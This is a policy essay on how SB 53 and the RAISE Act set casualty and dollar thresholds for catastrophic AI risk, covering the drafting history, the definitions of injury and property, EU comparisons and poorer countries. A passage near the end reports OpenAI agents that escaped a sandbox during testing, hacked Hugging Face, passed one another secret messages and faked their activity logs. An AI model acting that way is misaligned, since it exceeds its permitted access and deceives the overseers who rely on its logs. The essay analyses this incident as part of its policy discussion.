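A simpler defence of the differing ratios is that two-part thresholds may be meant to cover two kinds of disaster, those that kill people and those that destroy property, so nobody needed to make the figures match.

The natural disasters in the 2011 assessment support using separate tests for deaths and damage, because the two do not reliably rise together. These disasters were mostly earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and wildfires that had caused at least $100 million of damage. By the Department of Homeland Security's best estimate, about 40 percent of such disasters kill nobody, and half kill at most one person. Only 5 percent kill 26 or more, and about 1 percent kill 1,000 or more. A test of one death would therefore miss two-fifths of these disasters, and a test of 50 deaths would miss more than 95 percent. A mass shooting, by contrast, causes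 many deaths and hardly any damage.

The way officials set and changed the figures also suggests that they did not think they were maintaining an exchange rate. The Pentagon raised its dollar thresholds without changing the number of deaths, and Homeland Security chose each hazard's threshold according to the data and the demands on emergency services.

A designer can still make the two tests equally demanding, even if they catch different events. By requiring the same agreement before use for a fatal hazard and a $10 million hazard, the Pentagon has equated them for that decision, whether or not it meant to. The category doesn't help a programme manager who has time to fix only one of them decide which to fix. The defence explains why the ratios differ, but the people who apply a threshold still have to work with the equivalence it creates.

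### What a deliberate pairing looks like

A designer who had really matched deaths with money would leave traces in the document:

- It would state a value per death, where the value came from and the year of its prices.
- Injuries would have a definition and a weight of their own.
- The same value would connect deaths and money at every level of severity, apart from rounding.
- When officials revised the dollar figure, they would either check it against the death figure or explain why they hadn't.

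The first of these is the strongest evidence, because a regular pattern can come from a preference for round numbers, as China's injury figures show. Adding the two kinds of harm together, as Switzerland does, is also a strong sign, but a designer might carefully match two tests and still keep them separate because separate tests are easier to apply.

For a threshold like SB 53's, the drafters could keep the note very short, writing only that 50 deaths at $14.2 million each, in 2025 dollars, equal $710 million and that a serious injury counts as about a tenth of a death. If they preferred $1 billion, they could explain why in one more sentence.

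## Finding out whether the ratio was intended

SB 53 doesn't state a value per death, which would be the clearest sign that the ratio was intended, but its drafters could have used one without writing it into the law. Any trace would most likely be in earlier drafts, staff analyses for legislators, letters from supporters and opponents, or public statements by the bill's author. These records make it very unlikely that the drafters deliberately set a dollar value per death. They also show where much of the wording came from, but not who wanted to change 100 people to 50, or why.

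### How California's figures changed

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. The first version of SB 1047, from February 2024, used "mass casualties" as the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and $500 million of damage as the threshold for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes that a model commits on its own. Later amendments added mass casualties as an alternative threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, so the $500 million figure was in the bill before it was paired with a casualty test.

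Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, doubled the dollar threshold to $1 billion and set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. Governor Newsom's veto of his earlier bill doesn't explain the new figures. In the passages that legislative staff quoted, Newsom objected that the earlier bill selected models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them.

SB 53 began as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) already used the two figures to define "critical risk". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, developers could not retaliate against an employee who reported such a risk to the authorities. The figures originally determined which warnings the bill would protect. In July, Wiener expanded the bill to make large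 developers publish their safety plans, and he used the same figures to define the risks those plans must cover. According to *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), by the policy-tracking firm MultiState, Wiener called the expanded text "a working draft" and invited feedback.

| Text | Casualty test | Dollar test | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text, 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million of damage | None |
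| SB 53, March to early July 2025 | More than 100 people | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | $10 million |
| SB 53, committee amendments of July 16 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | $20 million |
| SB 53, September 5 | More than 50 people | The same, but lost share value does not count | $20 million |

The date of the change from 100 to 50 is easy to get wrong. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a July 16 hearing, gives the figure as 100 in both the summary and the comments. Only the text of the amendments, 32 pages in, strikes out 100 and inserts 50. Plain-text copies lose the strikethrough, so the line reads "more than 100 50 people".

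The change dates from the July hearing, where Wiener accepted the committee's amendments "as outlined in the analysis", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Anyone who compared only the July 8 and September 5 versions of the bill would probably attribute the change to September, when Wiener made many concessions to opponents.

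The same amendments rewrote the dollar test. Dropping "rights in money" narrowed it, although adding "loss of" property may have widened it a little. The September text then excluded falls in the value of shares. Because fewer kinds of loss counted towards the $1 billion, the dollar test became harder to meet, relative to the casualty test, than the doubling of the ratio alone suggests.

### What the staff explained

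Committee analyses are the best place to look for a reason for the ratio. California courts use them as evidence of what the Legislature meant, since legislators can read them before voting.

The July analysis does give a rationale for the definition of catastrophic risk. It comes from a working group of experts that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. The group advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger that AI models add to what earlier technologies create. In the staff's example, a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could guide them in making a new one.

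This argument supports the definition's list of dangerous capabilities, such as expert help with weapons, but not the thresholds of 100 people, 50 people or $1 billion, because it would be just as good if the bill required 5 casualties or 5,000.

The staff's only comment on the threshold's size was about the 100-person version, where they said the "high threshold" would capture "only the most dire situations". In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated the marginal-risk argument with 50 people and left that comment out.

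The staff gave reasons for several other numbers in July. They wanted a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare startups, and noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own transparency proposal. They pointed out that the computing threshold matched the one in SB 1047 and was ten times the European Union's. They delayed outside audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry four years to grow. But the change from 100 to 50 casualties appears only in the bill text, which follows a sentence about "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". Halving the number doesn't fit that description, so the staff either thought the change unimportant or didn't want to discuss it there.

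Later analyses add little. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), written for the Assembly's floor vote, reuses the committee's sentence about "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) has nearly the same words, and neither document explains the figures there. The Senate analysis also reprints a statement from Wiener's office that the Attorney General could adjust which developers the bill covers, although the September 5 amendments had removed that power. The comments in the committee's own September analysis pair the new figure of 50 people with the old phrase "rights in money or property". Staff were evidently copying from earlier documents under time pressure, so these repetitions are not independent evidence of what anyone intended.

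The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), from August, mentions neither figure. Its staff described the bill as a mixture of the working group's recommendations, modified parts of SB 1047 and input from others. The working group published its final report in June, at least two months after the figures of 100 people and $1 billion appeared, so the report can't be their source. It could still have influenced the change from 100 people to 50, but the passages on thresholds that staff quoted are about which developers to regulate and how to keep those rules up to date.

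### What supporters and opponents asked for

In an opening statement at the July hearing, Wiener said the revenue threshold was meant to avoid covering startups. Wiener described catastrophic risks by type, such as biological weapons and major cybercrimes, but neither Wiener nor the witnesses for and against the bill mentioned either harm figure. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin complained that the committee had had about a week to digest the material, which included a 53-page analysis.

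The outside groups that sponsored the bill also did not comment on the figures. In the letter that the committee printed in July, the Secure AI Project and its allies explained which companies the computing threshold would cover but did not discuss the size of a catastrophe. Anthropic's letter of support in September described the catastrophe threshold only as "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". Anyone who thought the exact figures expressed an important judgement about lives and money would probably have mentioned them.

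The opponents had more reason to attack the numbers. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups quoted both numbers when they argued that the definition was too broad, but they did not ask to change either. They objected that the bill covered dangers that ordinary software already creates, and that it counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. The Chamber of Progress, another trade association, called a number arbitrary, but it meant a $100 million computing-cost threshold that was no longer in the bill.

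This lack of dispute makes the staff's silence less revealing, because legislative analyses concentrate on disputed points. It also suggests that the lobbyists saw the figures as a rough label for a very large disaster. Raising the casualty threshold to 70 people would hardly affect a company's duties under SB 53, but removing cyberattacks from the definition could change them a great deal.

### New York and OpenAI

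New York's original RAISE Act set thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". SB 53's early text used the same two figures and the same unusual phrase. Two drafters are unlikely to have arrived at that combination independently. Both bills were before their legislatures in spring 2025, so the match doesn't show which drafter copied the other, and both may have relied on the same adviser or an older template.

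New York's later move to 50 is much easier to trace, because the figure came with the definition the state adopted from California's law. Cooley explains that Governor Hochul signed the original act only on condition that lawmakers amend it the next year. The deal followed last-minute negotiations that brought the act closer to California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

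The negotiators departed from some of California's numbers. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days. It also set a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations, where California's limit is $1 million for any violation. Since the negotiators were willing to differ from California on numbers they cared about, they apparently did not care much about the numbers that define a catastrophe. The doubling of New York's implied ratio is therefore almost certainly a side effect of adopting California's wording.

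The first edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, paired "hundreds of billions of dollars" of damage with severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals". The April 2025 edition kept the dollar range and changed "many" to "thousands". OpenAI can't have calculated the dollar range by multiplying a number of people by a value per life, unless it had a number in mind and didn't publish it. California's bills also started with a dollar figure and added a numerical casualty test later.

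Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy used the same dollar range three months before the first edition of OpenAI's framework. The simplest explanation is that the phrases were already circulating among AI companies. A statement from OpenAI about how it chose them would be much better evidence than this resemblance. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who testified for SB 53, cited OpenAI's framework at the July hearing, but only for its warning that models would soon be capable of severe harm.

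### Weighing four explanations

The figures could reflect a deliberate price on human life, bargaining over how much the law covers, borrowing from an earlier text, or a preference for round numbers. These explanations can overlap, since a negotiator may well propose a round number from someone else's bill, but each would leave different evidence in the record.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Missing evidence that would confirm it |
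|---|---|---|
| Deliberate price | The two figures move together, or someone states a value per casualty | A memo or email with the value and its source |
| Bargaining over scope | Changes follow requests and come with concessions | Notes of who asked for 50 and what they offered in return |
| Borrowing | The same figures and odd phrases appear in an earlier text | The earlier text that used 50, and its drafters' reasons |
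| Round numbers | Drafters move from one round figure to the next | A drafter's account of which other numbers they considered |

**A deliberate price** is the explanation that fits the record worst. If California had valued each casualty at $10 million, halving the casualty test should have halved the dollar test to $500 million. The committee left it at $1 billion, so this explanation would mean that California doubled its value per casualty to $20 million in the eight days between the July 8 text and the hearing.

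The numbers also don't support reading the change as a correction to a price that was too low. At $13.7 million, the Department of Transportation's VSL for 2024, $1 billion is equivalent to about 73 deaths. The old ratio of $10 million per death was too low by a factor of 1.37, and the new ratio of $20 million is too high by a factor of 1.46, so the amendment moved the ratio slightly further from the VSL. If some of the casualties are injuries, it takes more than 73 people to match $1 billion, and the move from 100 to 50 looks even less like a correction.

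The lack of any stated price is weaker evidence than the failure of the two figures to move together, because it depends on politicians' willingness to write down what a life is worth, and they have an obvious reason not to. Suppose a deliberate price would leave a public trace 70 percent of the time. A search would then find no trace 30 percent of the time if there was a deliberate price, and almost always if there wasn't, so finding none should cut the odds of a deliberate price to about a third of what they were.

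Bargaining shaped the rest of the definition. The trade groups had complained about the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" and about overlapping terms. By September, the harm had to come from a single incident, and the bill no longer defined "dangerous capability" separately. The committee's staff listed the exclusion of share losses among changes made "to address opposition concerns". San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that dozens of lines changed between September 2 and 5, narrowing the protection for whistleblowers. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

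But the change to 50 came seven weeks before those concessions, and it widened the law when opponents wanted to narrow it. If the change was part of a bargain, the most likely one is a trade within the July amendments, in which supporters got a lower casualty test and opponents got a dollar test without "rights in money". Both changes are in the same sentence of the bill, which suggests a trade. However, the committee described its July amendments as a package to "tighten and strengthen" the bill, and a lower casualty test would fit that aim without any trade.

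Borrowing is the best explanation for New York's 50, and probably for the 100 people and $1 billion that the two states had in common. It doesn't explain how California arrived at 50. The committee's July analysis compares SB 53 with the RAISE Act and says they define risks similarly, but the amendments in the same document moved California away from New York's figure. Borrowing also doesn't settle whether the ratio was intended. Whoever first wrote the pair of figures could in principle have calculated a price per life, and everyone who copied the figures would have passed on the result without knowing.

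**Round numbers** explain the values themselves. Wiener's bills went from $500 million to $1 billion of damage, from 100 casualties to 50, and from $100 million of revenue to $500 million. Every figure is a 1 or a 5 followed by zeros, and every change is a single step to the next such figure. Drafters who use only these numbers can't get an implied ratio near the 2024 VSL of about $14 million, because dividing one by another always gives a 1, 2 or 5 followed by zeros, such as $10 million, $20 million or $50 million. The closest available ratio was the $10 million they already had.

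A preference for round numbers doesn't explain why anyone wanted to change the threshold of 100 casualties. Most plausibly, someone on the committee or among the bill's supporters thought it was too high and chose the next round number down, while the dollar figure stayed the same. That would be a judgement about how many deaths and injuries make a catastrophe, but not about how many dollars they are worth.

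The people who negotiated the July amendments could probably say whether the ratio was intended. Otherwise, the places to look are the files of Wiener's office and the committee, the full text of the working group's report, and the record of the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which heard the bill the night before. An interim draft that set the threshold at 70 people, or paired the 50 people with $500 million, would be the best sign that somebody had compared the two figures.

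## Checking which harms the two tests count

SB 53's ratio of $20 million per casualty compares people with property damage and loss, which can be much less than the full cost of a disaster. If only half of a disaster's economic cost counts as property, it takes $2 billion of total cost to meet the $1 billion test, and the ratio becomes $40 million. More generally,

total cost per casualty = $20 million ÷ share of the cost that counts

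That share depends on a few undefined words. Both tests also apply only if a model contributes to the harm in one of the ways the law lists, so some disasters with hundreds of deaths would not count.

### Deaths and serious injuries

SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", and the definitions in other California statutes differ. The Penal Code's definition of "serious bodily injury" includes concussions and broken bones. The Labor Code's definition for workplace accidents generally requires a hospital stay for treatment, or lasting damage such as an amputation.

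Suppose an autonomous cyberattack on a city's traffic lights causes crashes in which 10 people die, 15 need hospital treatment and 30 go home with concussions. The criminal definition counts all 55, which meets the casualty test, but the workplace definition counts only the 25 who died or needed hospital treatment.

The statute's wording also varies. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the casualty test refers to "serious injury", the incident-reporting rules to "bodily injury", and a 24-hour rule for imminent dangers to "serious physical injury". A lawyer could argue that legislators meant the casualty test to include psychological harm because they wrote "physical" in the 24-hour rule but not in that test. That argument is fairly weak because the bill changed so quickly. It would be even harder to argue that an infection isn't an injury, because the same definition lists biological weapons.

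It is also unclear whether indirect deaths count. If a cyberattack closes a region's hospitals for a week, 60 more patients than usual might die, but doctors might not be able to tell which deaths the closures caused. SB 53 requires only that the developer's activities "materially contribute" to the deaths and that the deaths arise from the incident, not that anyone identify the victims. A developer could therefore include such deaths in its forecast, though after a real attack it could easily dispute the number.

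### Property damage and loss

SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property", so the dollar test isn't limited to physical property. California law already treats some purely digital assets as property. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a federal appeals court applying that law held that a company that registered internet domain names could be liable for relying on a forged letter to transfer one to a thief.

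The table gives the most likely treatment of common losses.

| Loss | Does it count? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrecked equipment or buildings | Yes | Damage to tangible property |
| Stolen money or cryptocurrency | Very probably | Theft is a listed kind of conduct, and property can be intangible |
| Erased data | Probably | Someone usually owns it, though its value may be hard to establish |
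| Cleanup | Partly | Repair costs measure damage, but emergency workers' overtime doesn't |
| Business interruption | Unsettled, probably not | A business doesn't yet own the profits it expects to make |
| Lost wages | Probably not | A worker doesn't yet own future pay |
| Fall in share prices | No | The statute excludes lost value of equity |

Business interruption matters most because it can be the largest cost of a cyberattack. California courts usually distinguish lost income from damage to property. After a 2015 gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of households from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost earnings. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court ruled that they couldn't recover purely economic losses through a negligence claim. The ruling concerns who can sue, so it doesn't settle what SB 53 means, but it shows that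 California lawyers treat the two kinds of loss differently. The removal of "rights in money" from the bill in July 2025 also suggests that SB 53 treats lost income separately from property damage.

The exclusion of share losses suggests that at least some people thought "loss of property" could cover a fall in value. If the phrase covered only things that someone destroyed or stole, a fall in a company's share price would never have counted, and the legislature would not have needed to exclude it. But the legislature may have added the exclusion just to be safe. The exclusion mentions only equity, so it is unclear whether a fall in the value of bonds or houses counts.

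Excluding equity makes economic sense. A company's shares fall partly because investors expect repair bills and lower profits, so adding that fall to the damage would count some of the loss twice.

An invented cyberattack on a port shows how much the reading matters:

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wrecked cranes and spoiled cargo | $450 million |
| Ransom payments | $50 million |
| Repairing computers | $100 million |
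| Lost profits | $700 million |
| Lost wages | $200 million |
| Total | $1.5 billion |

On the narrower reading, only the first three rows count. They add up to $600 million, which falls short of the dollar test. Adding lost profits brings the sum to $1.3 billion, which meets it. The narrower reading counts only 40 percent of the total cost, so an attack with this mix of losses would have to cost $2.5 billion to meet the test. On that reading, the ratio would be $50 million of total cost per casualty, two and a half times the figure from dividing the statute's two numbers.

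### What the model has to do

Neither figure matters unless the harm arises from a single incident in which a model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

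Accidents are the largest omission. Suppose a company lets a frontier model run a chemical plant, and the model misreads a sensor and vents a gas that kills 200 people. The model hasn't helped anyone build a weapon or evaded anyone's control. A human operator who made the same mistake would probably be guilty of manslaughter at most, and SB 53 lists murder but not manslaughter. The casualty test therefore doesn't apply, even though the deaths are about four times the number it requires.

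LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that the act excludes any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs a model to commit, however large. That is clearly right if the human supervises the attack throughout. It is less clear if a criminal types one instruction and leaves the model to work alone for a week, because the criminal directed the attack but arguably didn't oversee it. SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful" oversight or "cyberattack".

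The single-incident requirement, which New York also adopted, can exclude even listed conduct if its victims are spread over many events. The same is true of dollar losses. If a model steals $10 million from each of 150 banks in one night through the same software flaw, the $1.5 billion in thefts could count as one incident or as 150.

Leaseholders and insurers of the World Trade Center had a similar dispute, with billions of dollars at stake, over whether the attack by two planes was one "occurrence" or two. Juries decided it differently for different policies.

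SB 53 also leaves out three kinds of risk, whatever their size:

- Information from a model doesn't count if people can find it in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model.
- Harm that a model causes in combination with other software doesn't count unless the model materially contributed.
- Lawful activity of the federal government doesn't count. If the military used a frontier model in a lawful operation that killed 60 people, the developer would have no catastrophic risk to assess under SB 53.

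The last exclusion probably reflects states' limited power to regulate federal operations. It doesn't cover unlawful federal activity or anything done by state police or foreign governments, though those activities would still have to involve listed conduct to count.

### A $5.4 billion outage and a $6.3 billion theft

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft.

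Hardly any of that was damage in the ordinary sense, because the computers worked again once technicians had removed the bad file. Delta Air Lines, for example, reported about $380 million of lost revenue, mostly refunds and compensation, and $170 million of extra expenses, such as reimbursing stranded passengers and paying crews.

If only damaged or stolen property counts, Delta's contribution to the dollar test is close to zero. If extra spending also counts as a loss of property, because the airline lost money it had, Delta contributes $170 million, or 31 percent of Delta's total. Applying that share to all $5.4 billion gives about $1.7 billion. An airline isn't typical of large companies, so this figure is only illustrative, but it puts the outage above the dollar threshold on the broader reading, while the narrower reading puts it far below.

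SB 53 would not cover the outage on any reading, because no frontier model was involved. Even if a model had introduced the fault by mistake and engineers had then approved the update, that would not be among the types of conduct the law lists.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026 is almost the reverse case. EconoTimes' *Binance Says Oct. 29 Breach Affected $6.34 Billion in Digital Assets* (2026) reports that the exchange expected its estimate to change as token prices moved. By November 3, Binance put the amount frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion. Even if every dollar of that came back, the remaining loss would be

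$6.34 billion − $2.85 billion = $3.49 billion

Token prices would have to fall by more than 71 percent to bring the loss below $1 billion. Binance had replaced 98 percent of the missing tokens by October 31, but that moves the loss from the customers to the exchange without reducing it.

The wording therefore works best for theft. The two events cost similar amounts, but Binance's loss passes the dollar test easily, while CrowdStrike's depends on whether interrupted business counts as lost property. It is less clear whether the test includes the cost of securing Binance afterwards. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the exchange rebuilt its systems and withdrew affected engineers' credentials. Replacing a computer that hackers damaged seems to be a property loss, but new passwords seem more like a precaution if the old ones still worked.

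The rest of the definition is harder to apply to the theft. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the intruders combined a sham recruitment interview with doctored software for developers and one of Binance's own AI tools. The AI tool helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

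People evidently planned the campaign over several months, so it is hard to say that a model acted without meaningful human oversight. It also seems more natural to say that the hackers took control of the hijacked tool than that a model evaded its user's control, though an opposing lawyer could argue that it did. However large the loss, anyone applying SB 53 would have to resolve these questions and also determine whether the tool ran on a frontier model and whether that model materially contributed to the theft.

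### The EU's list of harms

The EU's AI Act manages without a dollar figure. Article 3 defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
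- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough, and so is an unlawful decision that hurts nobody physically. The rules still require judgement, because people can disagree about whether harm to a factory or a river is "serious". Since there is no dollar threshold, a company can't argue that $900 million of damage is $100 million short, or be sure that $900,000 is too little.

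In its draft guidance from September 2025, the Commission interprets "indirectly" broadly. If an AI system misreads a medical scan and a doctor who relies on the result harms a patient, the system's provider must report a serious incident. The Commission took comments until November 2025, so the final guidance may differ. The reporting duty for high-risk systems was due to start in August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it.

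The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code ranks harms by how quickly officials need to know about them, so it doesn't require an exchange rate between lives and dollars.

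SB 53's incident-reporting rules are a fairer comparison to the EU's than its definition of catastrophic risk, which mainly determines which risks a developer must plan for. The table assumes that each law's reporting duty covers the company and the system involved.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Serious incident in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| AI system misreads a scan and a patient dies | No | Yes |
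| Hiring system unlawfully rejects applicants by ethnicity | No | Yes |
| Developer loses control of a model, which breaks someone's leg | Yes | Yes, if the injury is serious |
| Model deceives its developer outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk, but harms nobody | Yes | Not by itself |

The EU's definition covers many more kinds of harm, but the last row shows that California's rules can apply earlier. SB 53 makes some warnings of a catastrophe reportable, while the EU's basic definition applies only once harm has occurred.

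### What a threshold signals about smaller harms

LawAI objects that SB 53's phrasing implies that a risk of 49 deaths isn't bad enough for an employee to raise with the government. LawAI expects the phrasing to deter whistleblowers, since nobody can calculate exactly how much harm a new technology will cause. New York already protects employees who warn of significant harm to even one person. A similar complaint applies to harms that appear in neither test, such as discrimination, and to small losses spread over millions of people. If companies treat the threshold as the legislature's view of what matters, they may neglect everything below it.

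A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the act was never meant to require a report of every security breach at an AI company. On this view, the figures only decide when one law's duties apply. The statute supports this, since it adds its duties to those under other laws and leaves existing rights and remedies alone, so the family of one person killed by a model can still sue.

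SB 53's incident reporting rules are a good test of the two views, because one injury is enough to make a loss of control or a theft of model weights reportable. The legislature evidently cared about how the injury happened, because losing control of a model is a warning even if only one person gets hurt.

The treatment of property is quite different. If a developer loses control of a model and nobody is hurt, property damage makes the incident reportable only when it exceeds $1 billion. Dividing that by one injury gives

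$1 billion ÷ 1 = $1 billion per injury

That is 50 times the ratio in the same statute's definition of catastrophic risk. The number comes from combining a rule about warnings with a rule about disasters, so it doesn't show that California values a broken leg at $1 billion. This is more evidence against reading such ratios as prices.

The gap comes partly from a late change to SB 53, listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The bill's whistleblower chapter still has a wider definition, under which stolen weights count if they lead to any property damage. But that definition only helps determine which employees get special protection, and doesn't require a company to report anything.

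The dollar test may also do little for those employees. SB 53 protects them when they warn of a danger "to the public health or safety" resulting from a catastrophic risk. A $6 billion theft could be a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't obviously endanger anyone's health or safety. An employee who foresaw such a theft might be protected only if the developer had also broken the law, for instance by lying about the risk.

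The single-injury rules also don't resolve the complaint about 49 deaths. Suppose a terrorist follows a model's expert instructions and kills 49 people with a nerve agent. Those rules wouldn't apply, because nobody stole the model's weights and the developer never lost control of it. The attack could only fall under the category for harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A lawyer could argue that it does, because the developer could have foreseen more than 50 casualties. The company could reply that the catastrophe never happened, and it isn't clear from the statute who is right.

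The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 tests the claim that other laws cover the rest. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says SB 53 didn't require a report because the hack caused no injury or catastrophic harm, and because it arose during a safety evaluation, which the law excludes.

The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because the exclusion covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" in the category for models that deceive their developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, but according to Mission Local, the agents also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Arguably, the test wasn't designed to elicit that deception. To count, the deception would still have to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state decided that the incident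 as a whole fell short, but I think the wording leaves room for disagreement.

Other laws did apply to the hack, as California's lawsuit over it shows, but they didn't give the state the information that SB 53 is meant to produce. California's Attorney General alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The state can use liability law to punish a company for a known incident, but that law is much less useful for finding out about others.

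The threshold's defenders are therefore right that nothing in SB 53 makes a smaller harm lawful or unimportant. The critics have a better case about the law's effects, at least for reporting, where no other law fills the gap. Ziosi and colleagues likewise conclude that California needs to ensure the government is told enough about serious incidents. It is harder to know whether the figures also lead companies to neglect smaller risks. LawAI's warning about whistleblowers is a prediction, and testing it would require evidence such as cases of employees who stayed silent because they expected fewer than 50 casualties.

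Lawmakers can widen reporting without lowering either figure. In 2025, New York's bill covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and a spokesperson for its Senate author told the San Francisco Public Press that these could include events that hadn't yet hurt anyone. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 also describes conduct instead of an amount and, according to The Next Web, would cover models that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, which is roughly what happened to Hugging Face.

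## Checking how the dollar test treats poorer places

SB 53's casualty test counts a victim in rural Malawi the same as one in San Francisco. Its dollar test gives less weight to destruction in poorer places, because the same physical damage costs fewer dollars where buildings, labor and equipment are cheaper. A disaster that ruins hundreds of thousands of poor people can therefore cause less than $1 billion in damage.

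### What $1 billion of damage looks like

Malawi, a low-income country in southern Africa, has about 22 million people. The house prices below are round-number assumptions about the cost of rebuilding a modest home, and the GDP figures are approximate.

| | United States | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP | $31 trillion | $12 billion |
| $1 billion as a share of GDP | 0.003 percent | 8 percent |
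| Cost of rebuilding a modest house | $400,000 | $5,000 |
| Houses that cost $1 billion to rebuild | 2,500 | 200,000 |

About 900,000 Malawians, or one in 25, would live in those 200,000 houses. The United States would have to suffer about $2.6 trillion in damage to lose the same share of its GDP as Malawi.

Cyclone Freddy, a disaster on roughly this scale, killed more than 600 people in Malawi in 2023 and displaced about 650,000, but the government estimated damage and economic losses at only about $500 million. A similar disaster caused by AI would easily meet the casualty test, but it would meet neither test if everyone escaped in time.

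The gap also exists within the United States. A disaster can cause $1 billion in losses by destroying 1,000 houses worth $1 million each or 10,000 mobile homes worth $100,000 each. Insurance widens the gap because insurers keep good records of what they pay out, while nobody may ever add up the losses of uninsured people.

Theft is a little different, because a stolen dollar has the same dollar value in any country. But poorer countries have fewer dollars to steal, and losing them does more harm. In 2016 hackers tried to transfer about $951 million from the account that Bangladesh's central bank held in New York, and stole about $81 million. Even the full amount would have been about $49 million short of SB 53's threshold.

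Exchange rates can also move a loss across the dollar threshold. In November 2023, Malawi's central bank devalued the kwacha from about 1,180 to 1,700 per dollar. Damage of 1.18 trillion kwacha was worth $1 billion before the change and $694 million after it, although rebuilding was no easier.

### Where the victims have to be

This matters only because the laws aren't limited to harm at home. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention a place. It refers to "more than 50 people" without requiring them to be Californians, and the definition of property is just as general.

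The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It sets no geographic limit on victims or property, so the natural reading is that harm abroad counts.

Courts usually presume that a state doesn't mean to regulate conduct elsewhere, but that presumption gives a company only a weak objection here. These laws mostly govern what a developer must assess and publish, and counting possible victims in Malawi doesn't regulate anyone there.

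Low prices in poor countries often won't change a developer's assessment. A model that could wreck Malawi's power grid could probably also attack a richer country's, where the damage would exceed $1 billion, so the developer would have to consider the risk anyway. The bias matters more if a model's most dangerous skill is breaking into old software that only poorer countries still run. It also matters after a disaster, when someone has to assess the harm done in one place.

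### How the VSL changes with income

Comparing SB 53's ratio with the value of life in poorer countries requires local VSLs, and most countries have no good studies. Economists usually start from a US figure and scale it:

local VSL = US VSL × (local income ÷ US income)^*e*

The exponent *e* is the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by one percent. If a country has half the US income, its VSL is half the US VSL with an elasticity of 1, and 29 percent below the US VSL with an elasticity of 0.5.

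In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) estimated the elasticity from 953 wage-based VSLs in 68 studies. They measured how the logarithms of VSL and income varied together, and corrected for the tendency to publish high results. The elasticity was about 0.5 in the US studies and 1.1 in the others. Because 1.1 was statistically indistinguishable from 1, they used 1 to calculate VSLs for 189 countries.

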